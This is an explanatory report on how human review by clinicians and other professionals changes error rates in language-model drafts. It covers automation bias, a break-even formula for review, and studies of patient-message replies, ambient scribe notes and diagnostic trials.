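# Supervised and Unsupervised Use of Language Models by Professionals: How Human Review Changes Errors

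## What changes when a professional reviews a model's output?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Doctors use these programs to draft notes and letters, lawyers to draft briefs and search for precedents, and programmers to write code. The text is fluent whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a false or invented statement in that text, such as a citation of a court case that does not exist. Anyone who uses a model at work therefore has to decide whether somebody should read its output before it takes effect.

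In this report, "supervised" use means that a person checks the model's output. It is unrelated to supervised learning in computer science, which is a way of building a system from examples that people have labelled with the right answers.

Supervised use often leaves fewer errors than unsupervised use, but a reviewer can miss a wrong output or change a right one into a wrong one. Whether review helps depends on how often the model errs, how well the reviewer checks, and when they check.

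### One reply to a patient

Hospitals already use models to draft replies to patients' messages, and *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* includes one such draft. A patient had written about a knee, an elbow and some test results. According to the model's 103-word draft, it was good to hear that the knee had improved, the elbow might need an x-ray or a referral for physical therapy, and no test results were available yet. The physician sent a 59-word reply instead. Suppose the results had come in an hour before the model produced its draft. The sentence about them would then be false, and it would matter whether the physician or the patient read it first.

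In direct use, the system sends its reply to the patient without anyone at the practice having read it, so an error can leave the patient waiting for results that are already in the file. An early British example was Babylon Health's symptom checker, a chatbot that offered patients of a National Health Service practice assessments and advice at any hour. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that the health-care regulator raised concerns about the chatbot in 2018, including that it had failed to detect heart attacks.

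In review before release, a professional reads each output and can change or discard it before it takes effect. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a patient portal where, between October 2023 and August 2024, software drafted a reply to each incoming message and the clinician could start from the draft, start from scratch or use the ordinary reply screen. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). In the example, a physician who opens the patient's test results will see that the sentence is wrong and rewrite it, but the error can't be detected from the draft alone. Review therefore doesn't guarantee that errors are caught. In a simulated exercise that Medical Economics covered, all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply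 containing an error.

In an audit, a person checks all the outputs, or a sample, after they have taken effect. A nurse who reviews the week's replies on Friday may find a false sentence and write to the patient, who has by then lost several days. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, an audit can reveal a recurring fault but may not undo the harm in a particular case. By the same account, checking every output before it is used is the only control that can prevent a false claim from doing damage, but it is also the slowest and most expensive.

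With escalation, the system handles some cases alone and passes the others to a person. It might confirm appointments by itself, for example, but pass on any message that mentions a symptom or a result. A clinician will see a false sentence only if the system passes on the message containing it. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* notes growing interest in a similar kind of sorting, in which tools scan incoming messages and flag the urgent ones for clinicians. The EDPS warns against assuming that a handover will happen when it should, since a system can register high uncertainty and still continue if its designers gave it no way to defer. Overall accuracy also doesn't determine how well a system sorts cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability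 target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

In the reverse arrangement, the physician writes the reply, and the model compares it with the record and flags the sentence about the results. Prescribing systems that warn of dangerous orders have worked this way for years, and researchers are now trying it on longer texts. Machine reviewers, like human ones, miss mistakes and raise false alarms. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a model looked for mistakes in published AI papers. People examined its 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83%). In a separate test, the model found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted.

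*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses other names for these arrangements. A human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance. These labels describe assigned roles, and practice can differ from them. The EDPS argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even though a person approved it.

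### Automation bias and automation complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without checking it against other information, or in spite of that information, and to miss problems the system did not flag. Psychologists studied it in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, calls following a wrong suggestion in this way an error of commission, and missing a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it an error of omission.

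The reply about the elbow can illustrate both kinds of error. A physician who sends the sentence about missing results, although the results are one click away, commits an error of commission. Suppose the patient had also mentioned numb fingers and the draft left this out. A physician who tidies the paragraph on the elbow and sends the reply without addressing the fingers commits an error of omission. Omissions like this are hard for a reviewer to catch because the draft contains no sentence to doubt, so the physician has to go back to the patient's message to find them.

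Skitka measured both errors in a simulated flight task with 80 undergraduates, half of whom had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges were always right. On six of the 100 events the aid stayed silent, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Over the whole task, students with the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with 84 for the others. We can infer little about physicians from the sizes of these effects in undergraduates, but it is worth keeping in mind that an imperfect aid raised total accuracy while producing mistakes that unaided people hardly ever made.

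*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found a similar effect when software checked people's work, rather than the reverse. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more of the prescribing errors than a comparison group that worked without alerts. They seem to have taken the absence of an alert to mean that the prescription was safe.

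Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. For example, a physician might open the results page for each of the first fifty drafts, find no errors, and then start opening it for only one draft in ten. That physician has become complacent, even if no draft has been wrong yet. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system is generally reliable, they are handling several tasks at once, and they are at the end of a shift.

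Researchers distinguish automation bias from complacency in different ways. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, whereas Skitka counts both kinds of error as automation bias. A review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Skitka's division is more useful for someone reading drafts because it separates wrong content from missing content.

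### The arithmetic of review

Four quantities are enough to compare review before release with direct use. The draft error rate, p, is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer both notices and puts right. The false-correction rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. The released error rate, r, is the share of outputs that are wrong when they take effect. Then:

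r = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

The term p(1 − c) is the share of drafts that are wrong and get past the reviewer, and (1 − p)f is the share that are right until the reviewer makes them wrong. Under direct use, nobody corrects or introduces errors, so r equals p. The formula follows from the definitions, provided that every output is either right or wrong, and no experiment could refute it, but experiments are needed to measure p, c and f.

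The catch rate depends on how many errors are flagged and how many of those are then corrected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error checking in the American food-assistance programme. In its main scenario, a model flags 80% of the detectable errors and a person successfully corrects 80% of the real errors among those flags, for a catch rate of 64%. The number of edits does not measure the catch rate, because an edit can change a text without correcting an error, as may have happened when the physician cut 103 words to 59.

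A doctor reviewing a model's output can make a false correction, changing a correct reply into a wrong one, by misreading a record or acting on a hunch. The French data protection authority, the CNIL (2024), notes that human intervention can worsen an automated system's results, either because people accept its suggestions blindly or because they reject them on principle. Factory inspectors have long faced the equivalent problem, and *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* distinguishes rejecting a good item from passing a defective one.

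Text differs from factory goods in that rejecting a good draft does not reduce accuracy if the replacement is also good. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) illustrates this, though with models as both writer and reviewer. A model that reviewed its own answers rejected 18 of the correct ones, or 35%. When it revised those 18, it made three wrong and left the other 15 unchanged. Review therefore spoiled about 6% of all the correct answers (f). The same reviewer detected errors at the highest rate of any condition tested, but its review did not significantly improve accuracy.

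Real reviewers fall somewhere between two extremes, and the formula covers both. At one extreme, the reviewer approves every draft, so c and f are both zero and r equals p. The practice then gets the same error rate as it would from using the model directly, but with a delay. At the other, the reviewer discards every draft and writes the reply unaided, with a personal error rate of e that doesn't depend on the draft. This reviewer corrects a share 1 − e of the wrong drafts and spoils a share e of the right ones, so the formula reduces to r = e and the model's error rate no longer affects the result.

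Two cases with invented numbers illustrate how the formula behaves. In both, the reviewer introduces errors into 2% of correct drafts. The weaker model makes errors in 20% of drafts, and its reviewer catches 60% of those errors. The stronger model makes errors in 2% of drafts, and its reviewer, who seldom sees a mistake, catches 30% of them.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Weaker model (p = 20%, c = 60%, f = 2%) | Stronger model (p = 2%, c = 30%, f = 2%) |
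|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong drafts that the reviewer puts right | 120 | 6 |
| Wrong drafts that get through | 80 | 14 |
| Right drafts that the reviewer spoils | 16 | about 20 |
| Wrong when sent | 96 (r = 9.6%) | about 34 (r = 3.4%) |

Review roughly halves the weaker model's errors but raises the stronger model's error rate from 2% to 3.4%. The main reason is that 98% of the stronger model's drafts are already correct, so even a small false-correction rate can add more errors than review removes. The reviewer also caught a smaller share of the stronger model's errors, but catching 60%, as with the weaker model, would still have left an error rate of 2.8%, which is worse than sending the drafts unread.

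There is a draft error rate at which review makes no difference, because the reviewer mends exactly as many drafts as he or she spoils. To find it, set r equal to p:

p = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

pc = (1 − p)f

p = f/(c + f)

Review removes more errors than it adds only when the model's error rate is above the break-even rate. For the reviewer of the stronger model, the break-even rate is 0.02/0.32, or 6.25%. That model errs in 2% of drafts, so review adds errors on balance. For the reviewer of the weaker model, the break-even rate is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%. That model errs in 20% of drafts, so review removes errors on balance.

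The result is sensitive to f, the false-correction rate. If f falls from 2% to 0.2%, the break-even rate for the stronger model falls from 6.25% to about 0.7%, and review lowers that model's error rate from 2% to 1.6%. If reviewers never spoiled correct work, review could never add errors. So anyone who argues that a good model is better left alone, or that review is always worth having, needs an estimate of how often reviewers spoil correct work, which the catch rate alone does not provide.

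### What the identity leaves out

First, the calculation counts all errors equally, whether they are clumsy phrases about the knee or false statements about test results. With the stronger model, the reviewer corrects 6 drafts per thousand and introduces errors into about 20, so review still reduces harm if the average error it removes is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as the average error it introduces. That could easily be true where reviewers concentrate on dangerous errors and their own mistakes are mostly trivial, but it could also be false. The EDPS (2026) sensibly advises that oversight should be proportionate to risk, with more formal and robust checks for high-risk uses and lighter ones for the rest.

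Review also takes time, which the formula leaves out, and a draft can even lengthen the job. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes one study in live use in which access to drafts from GPT-4, a 2023 model, was associated with more time spent reading, no change in time spent replying, and longer replies. In the New York data, the software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that got no response, which gave staff more to look at. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors and likewise concluded that faulty drafts may take up more of physicians' time.

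Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, takes that time into account. In his model, checking saves time overall only while the draft error rate exceeds the average time needed to find an error divided by the extra time needed to deal with an escaped error later rather than repair it during review. If an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with once it escapes, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. This threshold differs from f/(c + f) because Lijo assumes that repaired drafts are sound and that reviewers make no false corrections, while the identity assumes that checking takes no time. A practice where checking takes time and reviewers make false corrections would have reason to stop checking at a higher draft error rate than either calculation suggests. Lijo's figures are illustrative too, and his model has not been tested on human reviewers.

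The same person's c and f can change. The catch rate can fall as errors become rare, since people look less hard for what they seldom find, so a catch rate measured on an error-prone model may not hold for its successor. The two rates also tend to move together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a signal detection task, the psychologist's term for picking out a faint signal from noise. In such tasks, people who grow more suspicious catch more real faults and also object to more things that were fine. An instruction to be stricter may therefore raise both c and f, and whether r improves depends on p.

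Finally, the identity describes one reviewer. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors, together they leave 16% (40% of 40%) only if the second is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error. If both miss the same errors, 40% remain. The second reviewer can also spoil correct drafts. Sending the stronger model's replies through another identical and independent review would raise the error rate from 3.4% to 4.3%, and further rounds would move it closer to the break-even rate of 6.25%.

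The evidence on how much reviewers' misses overlap is mixed. Skitka compared 48 pairs of students with 48 who worked alone on the flight task and found that a second crew member reduced neither omission nor commission errors, although the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, while all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we don't know how much pooling the systems increased f. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where he had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

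## How many errors do clinicians catch in model-written messages and notes?

To measure a catch rate, researchers need to know which drafts contain errors and see what the reviewer sends. Joshua Biro and colleagues did this in a simulation of replies to patients, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. The physicians missed about two-thirds of the drafts with errors. Few other studies of clinical messages or notes have measured a catch rate. Most instead count the errors in unreviewed drafts or the words that clinicians change.

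### Twenty physicians, four wrong drafts

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each read 18 patient messages with drafted replies, edited the replies as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics lists. One misspelled a medication's name, another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

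The medical reference service epocrates reports that when 20 physicians reviewed four model-written drafts containing errors, 13 to 15 of them failed to address each error, and 7 to 9 (35% to 45%) sent each draft unedited. Only one physician corrected all four. On average, physicians caught about one third of the erroneous drafts. This estimate is rough because it rests on four errors and 20 reviewers, and a different set of errors could easily have changed it.

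Similar numbers of physicians missed each error, which is surprising because the errors took different kinds of checking to find. The typo was visible in the draft, but physicians had to know the current vaccination advice to notice that the draft's was outdated, and they had to go back to the message and think about the diagnosis to notice the ketoacidosis. Yet at least 13 physicians missed the typo, compared with 15 for the ketoacidosis. Perhaps many of them only skimmed the drafts, which would fit the number of unedited replies. But skimming can't fully explain the misses, because if 13 to 15 physicians missed an error and 7 to 9 sent the draft unedited, then between 4 and 8 edited the draft without correcting the error.

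Four of the 18 drafts were wrong, an error rate of 22%. If physicians caught a third of these errors and introduced none into the other drafts, about 15% of the released drafts would still be wrong. Review therefore probably helped compared with direct use, but much less than a patient might hope. The study's main outcome was whether physicians dealt with the four errors, so it gives no false-correction rate, meaning how often physicians made a correct draft wrong. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, and some of those who let the ketoacidosis through might also have missed it when writing unaided.

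In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, 75% considered them safe to use and 70% considered them accurate. Their opinion was understandable, since most of the drafts were fine and physicians wouldn't mark a draft down for an error they missed. A hospital that asks clinicians whether the drafts seem safe will therefore learn little about what share of errors they catch.

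### How often the drafts are wrong

The researchers chose the mix of drafts in the simulation, so it doesn't measure how often a model errs in practice. The early figures on that come from GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. When researchers at Mass General Brigham had GPT-4 draft replies to patients, 58% of the replies were acceptable without editing and 7% would have been unsafe if left unedited. The remaining 35% presumably needed editing but were safe. The error rate is therefore 7% if only unsafe replies count as errors, and 42% if every reply that needed editing counts.

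GPT-4 did worse on discharge summaries, which tell patients and their other doctors what happened in hospital. Williams, Bains and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, had it summarise the notes of 100 emergency visits. Only 33% of the summaries were free of errors. Emergency doctors found inaccuracies in 10%, invented information in 42% and omissions in 47%. Some of the inventions are less worrying, because GPT-4 was filling in words that the hospital had removed from the notes to protect patients' privacy, or adding follow-up instructions that often suited the patient but were not in the note. If these are not counted as errors, 47% of the summaries were error-free.

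Newer systems can write drafts that clinicians like much better. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages without telling them which system wrote each one. Replies from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025, averaged 4.27 and 4.39 out of 5. Drafts from the tool built into Epic, a widely used medical records system, averaged 2.95, and the clinicians expected them to need the most editing. These ratings are opinions about quality, and the study did not establish that any of the replies were safe.

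*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford, counted errors in real messages. A physician checked 100 AI drafts from between October 2024 and January 2025 and found at least one error in 57. The rate for ordinary drafts is probably lower, because the team chose half of the sample from drafts that its error-checking software had already flagged. In a larger sample of 1,570 drafts, the basic version of that software flagged 350, or 22%. That figure may be too low, since the same version flagged only 43 of the 100 drafts in the first sample, compared with the physician's 57.

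An ambient scribe is a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians rated 356 drafts of their own notes and found omissions in 18% and invented information in 11.5%. Another 9.3% contained something from the conversation that the scribe had misattributed or should have left out.

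In 19 drafts, or 5.3%, the physicians found an error that carried a risk of serious or imminent harm if uncorrected. One was an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another was a statement that the patient had diabetes. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot and could report only the errors they noticed, so the true rates may well be higher.

Researchers at MedStar Health found a far higher error rate when they tested two commercial scribes, with errors in 70% of notes (Biro, 2025, *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*). Medical residents and researchers read out scripts that the team had made from 11 real consultations, and the residents then searched the drafts for errors. They found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 drafts. The 70% is therefore the share of drafts with errors before any clinician had corrected them, not the share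 of wrong notes in patients' records. A draft that overemphasized an irrelevant steroid injection also counts the same as one that linked a contrast agent to the wrong test.

Differences in how strictly reviewers count errors can alone produce gaps this large. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to search the resulting 565 notes for errors. They then used separate model runs to try to refute each candidate error. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes, and two clinicians checked samples of the surviving errors and upheld 32 of 33. When the team varied the standard of proof on a sample of the same notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%.

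Fox and colleagues also cite a preprint in which a scribe company reports that its automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of its AI-written notes, while clinicians working without the reviewer found errors in 6.2%. Either the clinicians missed many errors or the software flagged too much, and these figures don't show which. Calculating a released error rate requires the same standard of error for p and c.

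### What the amount of editing measures

Software can easily count the words that clinicians change, but that count doesn't necessarily measure how well they review. At Davis, the scribe's vendor supplied such counts for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words.

If the unedited notes were as likely as any others to contain a serious error, about 8 notes in every 1,000 (14.9% of 5.3%) would have entered the record with a serious error uncorrected. If the physicians left unedited only the notes that they had read closely and correctly judged sound, the number would be zero. The editing data fit both cases because they don't show whether anyone read the unedited notes carefully.

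Heavy editing is not a much better guide to whether clinicians caught errors. The pilot's ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 of the drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes for which the vendor had counts. The family doctors, who did find faults in some of their drafts, changed 8.3%. An important correction can also be very small. One draft at Davis reported the results of an electrocardiogram as those of an echocardiogram, which a physician can correct by changing a single word.

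Clinicians edit notes for many reasons, including to add information the model didn't have. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examines 30,000 encounters in which clinicians used a commercial scribe. It estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contain something that the clinician added and that the model's inputs did not support. A clinician might add a recent laboratory result or an observation that nobody spoke aloud. Whether this counts as catching an error depends on whether a draft is wrong when it omits information the scribe never received. The authors have ties to Abridge, a scribe company, and they used language models to sort the edits.

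Other edits concern tone and convention. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced passages of a draft, they added hedging more often than they removed it. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described correcting errors and restoring missing details, but also rewriting text to fit the norms of their specialty, with billing and legal scrutiny in mind. Personal habit seems to matter too. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) grouped 207 clinicians by how heavily they edited, classing 84.5% as moderate editors and 13.5% as intensive ones. The groups did not differ significantly in their mix of specialties.

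*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), the Dartmouth study of patient messages, compared drafts from several models with replies that clinicians had written. It estimated how much a clinician would have to add and delete to turn each draft into the clinician's reply. The study used nearly all of its 146,000 conversations to train models, and made the comparisons on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. The researchers did not observe anyone editing, and the hospital did not allow their models to draft live replies.

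By this measure, the best drafts would reduce clinicians' edits by 25% to 26%. The reduction was 24% when one clinician's reply served as the draft for another. Competent clinicians evidently write quite different replies to the same message, so a draft can need heavy rewriting without containing any mistake.

Some of the differences look like faults. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special prompting or training did so in 2%. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, guesses that drafts will help substantially only once physicians have to edit less than 30% of the content. That threshold measures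 effort, and a hospital could reach it simply because its physicians had stopped correcting the drafts.

### Why omissions are harder to spot

Omissions are the most common error in scribe notes by most counts. They made up 83% of the errors from one product in the MedStar test and 54% of those from the other. On all five platforms in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, omissions outnumbered false additions by roughly five to one or more. Fox and colleagues classed only 23.1% of their findings as omissions, but 15.4% of the notes contained an omission, close to the 18% at Davis. Omissions' share of the total depends partly on what else reviewers count.

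False statements should be easier to catch than omissions, because the clinician only has to recognise that what is written is wrong. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested described physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations, and a clinician who reads that part of the note with the call in mind should see the error. A clinician can catch a missing detail, such as the CT scan that one of the Davis drafts left out, only by remembering the consultation.

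Biro points out that clinicians may also find it harder to recall missing details when they review their notes after seeing several more patients. The Davis physicians rated their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. Their form had a direct question about whether the draft had left out anything they would have included, and this may have helped them find omissions they would have overlooked while tidying a note at the end of a clinic.

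People also disagree more about omissions than about other errors. In the study of discharge summaries, the two reviewers initially agreed on 91.9% of their judgements about omissions, compared with 95.8% for inaccuracies and 93.6% for inventions. The small gap makes sense because a reviewer must decide that something belonged in the summary before calling it an omission.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, likewise concludes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. The reasoning is persuasive, but no study seems to have measured catch rates separately for omissions and false statements in model-written clinical text. The patient-message simulation hardly helps, since its physicians overlooked a visible typo almost as often as a missed diagnosis, and its four errors are too few to support a comparison.

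### Errors before and after review

No published study appears to have counted errors in the same model-written notes or messages before and after clinicians reviewed them, which would be the obvious way to measure what review achieves. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that only limited work has compared real AI scribe drafts with the finished notes.

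The nearest equivalent is a 2018 study of speech recognition, an older technology that types what a doctor dictates. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* followed 217 notes through three stages. The error rate was 7.4% in the software's version, 0.4% after a professional transcriptionist edited it, and 0.3% after the physician reviewed and signed it. Review reduced the error rate by about 96%, but nearly all of that reduction came from the transcriptionist, whose whole job was to correct the text.

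The physicians may have caught a larger share of the clinically significant errors than of errors overall. Clinically significant errors made up 8.9% of the errors that remained after the transcriptionist's edit and 6.4% of those in the signed notes. Combined with the fall in the overall error rate, this suggests that the physicians removed very roughly half of the significant errors that reached them, though the published rates are too heavily rounded to give a firm figure. *For the record* also reports that clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review, but these figures may come from the same study.

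It would be risky to expect similar results from doctors who review an AI scribe's notes. Dictation software is designed to transcribe everything the doctor says, and its mistakes are often words that make no sense in context. An AI scribe writes fluent sentences and omits some of what was said. Its draft also usually goes straight to the doctor, without a transcriptionist checking it first, so the modest improvement at the signing stage may be a better guide than the 96%.

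Researchers could use the 146,681 patient messages that Chen and colleagues collected to properly test how many errors clinicians catch. Each message comes with the model's draft and the reply the clinician sent. Independent physicians could mark the errors in the draft and the reply for a few hundred messages, without knowing which was which. Researchers would have to exclude replies written from scratch, since those clinicians weren't correcting a draft. The rest would show how many errors clinicians corrected, missed and added.

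## Do physicians who use a model do better than the model alone?

Researchers can also estimate the value of a physician's check without tracking each draft through review. They compare error rates on the same cases for physicians working alone (e), a model working alone (p), and physicians who can use the model (r).

A trial with no model-only arm can compare only r with e, which shows whether the model helps the physician. A hospital deciding whether a physician should check the model needs to compare r with p, which shows whether adding the physician improves on the model alone. The two comparisons can give different answers, as an invented example shows.

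Suppose that a model misdiagnoses 10 of 100 cases and a physician misdiagnoses 20, including 4 that the model also gets wrong. Only the model is right in 16 cases, and only the physician is right in 6. A physician who always recognised the better answer would make only the 4 shared errors. One who can't tell which answer is better, and sides with the model half the time, will get 11 of these 22 cases wrong and make 15 errors in total. That is fewer than the 20 the physician would make alone, but more than the model's 10. To improve on the model, the physician must choose correctly in at least 17 of the 22 cases.

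### GPT-4 and fifty physicians

The best-known trial to include all three comparisons tested GPT-4 at the end of 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have had them in its training data. All the physicians could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4.

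For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group the answer came from. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so there was no clear benefit, but the result doesn't exclude a modest one.

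GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Goh and colleagues estimated that it scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, with an interval from 2 to 30 points. The interval is wide partly because the model answered only six cases, three times each.

GPT-4 alone scored 92% and physicians using it scored 76%, but adding a physician may not have caused the 16-point gap, because the prompts also differed. For the model alone, the researchers wrote and refined a prompt that included the case and the questions. The physicians were given an account and typed whatever they liked. Of the 50 physicians, 29 had never used the chatbot before or used it less than once a month. Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompts may explain the gap, and that hospitals could train physicians in prompting or build tested prompts into their software.

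The researchers also didn't show physicians GPT-4's answer to their own prompt and ask the physicians to correct it. A physician counted as having used the model whether they asked it one question about a laboratory result or pasted in the whole case. Some physicians may have scored badly because they never got a good answer from the model, and others because they got one and rejected it. Only the rejections would tell us about review, and we can't identify them from the scores. We therefore can't calculate a catch rate or a false-correction rate from the trial.

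The scoring may also have favoured the model. A physician spent about nine minutes on a typical case and had to decide how many findings were worth typing out, whereas GPT-4 could fill in every box without time pressure. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a correct answer, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 2.8.

A follow-up trial from the same group, published in 2025, tested physicians on management decisions, such as which treatment to start or which test to order. This time physicians with GPT-4 did better than physicians without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. So physicians can sometimes benefit from a model when they have only a chatbot and their own prompts, but even in this more favourable trial they did not measurably outperform the model alone.

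### What 106 experiments found

A single trial of six cases provides limited evidence. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), at least 20 of the experiments were in medicine.

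The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the system, the combination did better than people alone, but when the system was better, adding a person made its results worse. This makes sense if people who are good at a task are also good at judging when a suggestion is wrong. In the example above, the physician did worse than the model and also had to decide which of the two to believe.

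"Better than the best of the two" is a demanding standard, and using the model can be the right choice even when the result falls short of it, as it was for the physician who finished with 15 errors. The split also compares different experiments, and those in which the system was ahead may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of task or how much the participants knew about the system's record. The meta-analysis appeared in 2024, so it provides little evidence about how people work with models released since.

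Medical Economics also describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. The news report presents this as much the same result, but it is weaker. The physician's time may be wasted if the team is no better than the model, but the physician's involvement harms patients only if the team is worse.

### Physicians editing a model's plan

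*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, comes closer to real review because physicians received the model's finished work and could change it. The study's system, g-AMIE, was built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model Google has since replaced. It interviews a patient by text chat but may not give the patient a diagnosis or personal medical advice. It then writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

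A primary care physician then opens the case at a convenient time. The physician sees the full transcript beside the note and the draft message, and can edit the note and the message but not the transcript. Nothing reaches the patient until the physician approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. In this report's terms, g-AMIE's diagnosis and plan are reviewed before release, but the interview is not.

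Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. In each scenario, the actor chatted once with g-AMIE, once with a physician who had about five years' experience or less, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice, and they wrote their own notes. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without being told whether a person or a machine had done the interview. Independent physicians rated the notes before and after the reviewers edited them.

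The raters preferred g-AMIE's work to that of both groups of clinicians, but Vedadi and colleagues say that the study probably underestimates the clinicians, who had no training in interviewing patients by text while withholding advice. The comparison of edited and unedited notes doesn't depend on how good those clinicians were, because it compares the draft a patient would have received under direct use with the same draft after review.

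The edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. The raters saw no difference in the other 43. Edits by the same group of reviewers improved the junior physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10. The edits had a smaller effect on g-AMIE's treatment plans. Across the measures of care, the researchers found no statistically significant improvement from the edits.

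The reviewers themselves judged that about 40% of the sections they read across all three groups needed a clinically significant edit. For g-AMIE's plans, the share was about half, and the reviewers often added an investigation or called for more urgent care. The independent raters, however, most often complained that the reviewers had not edited the notes appropriately.

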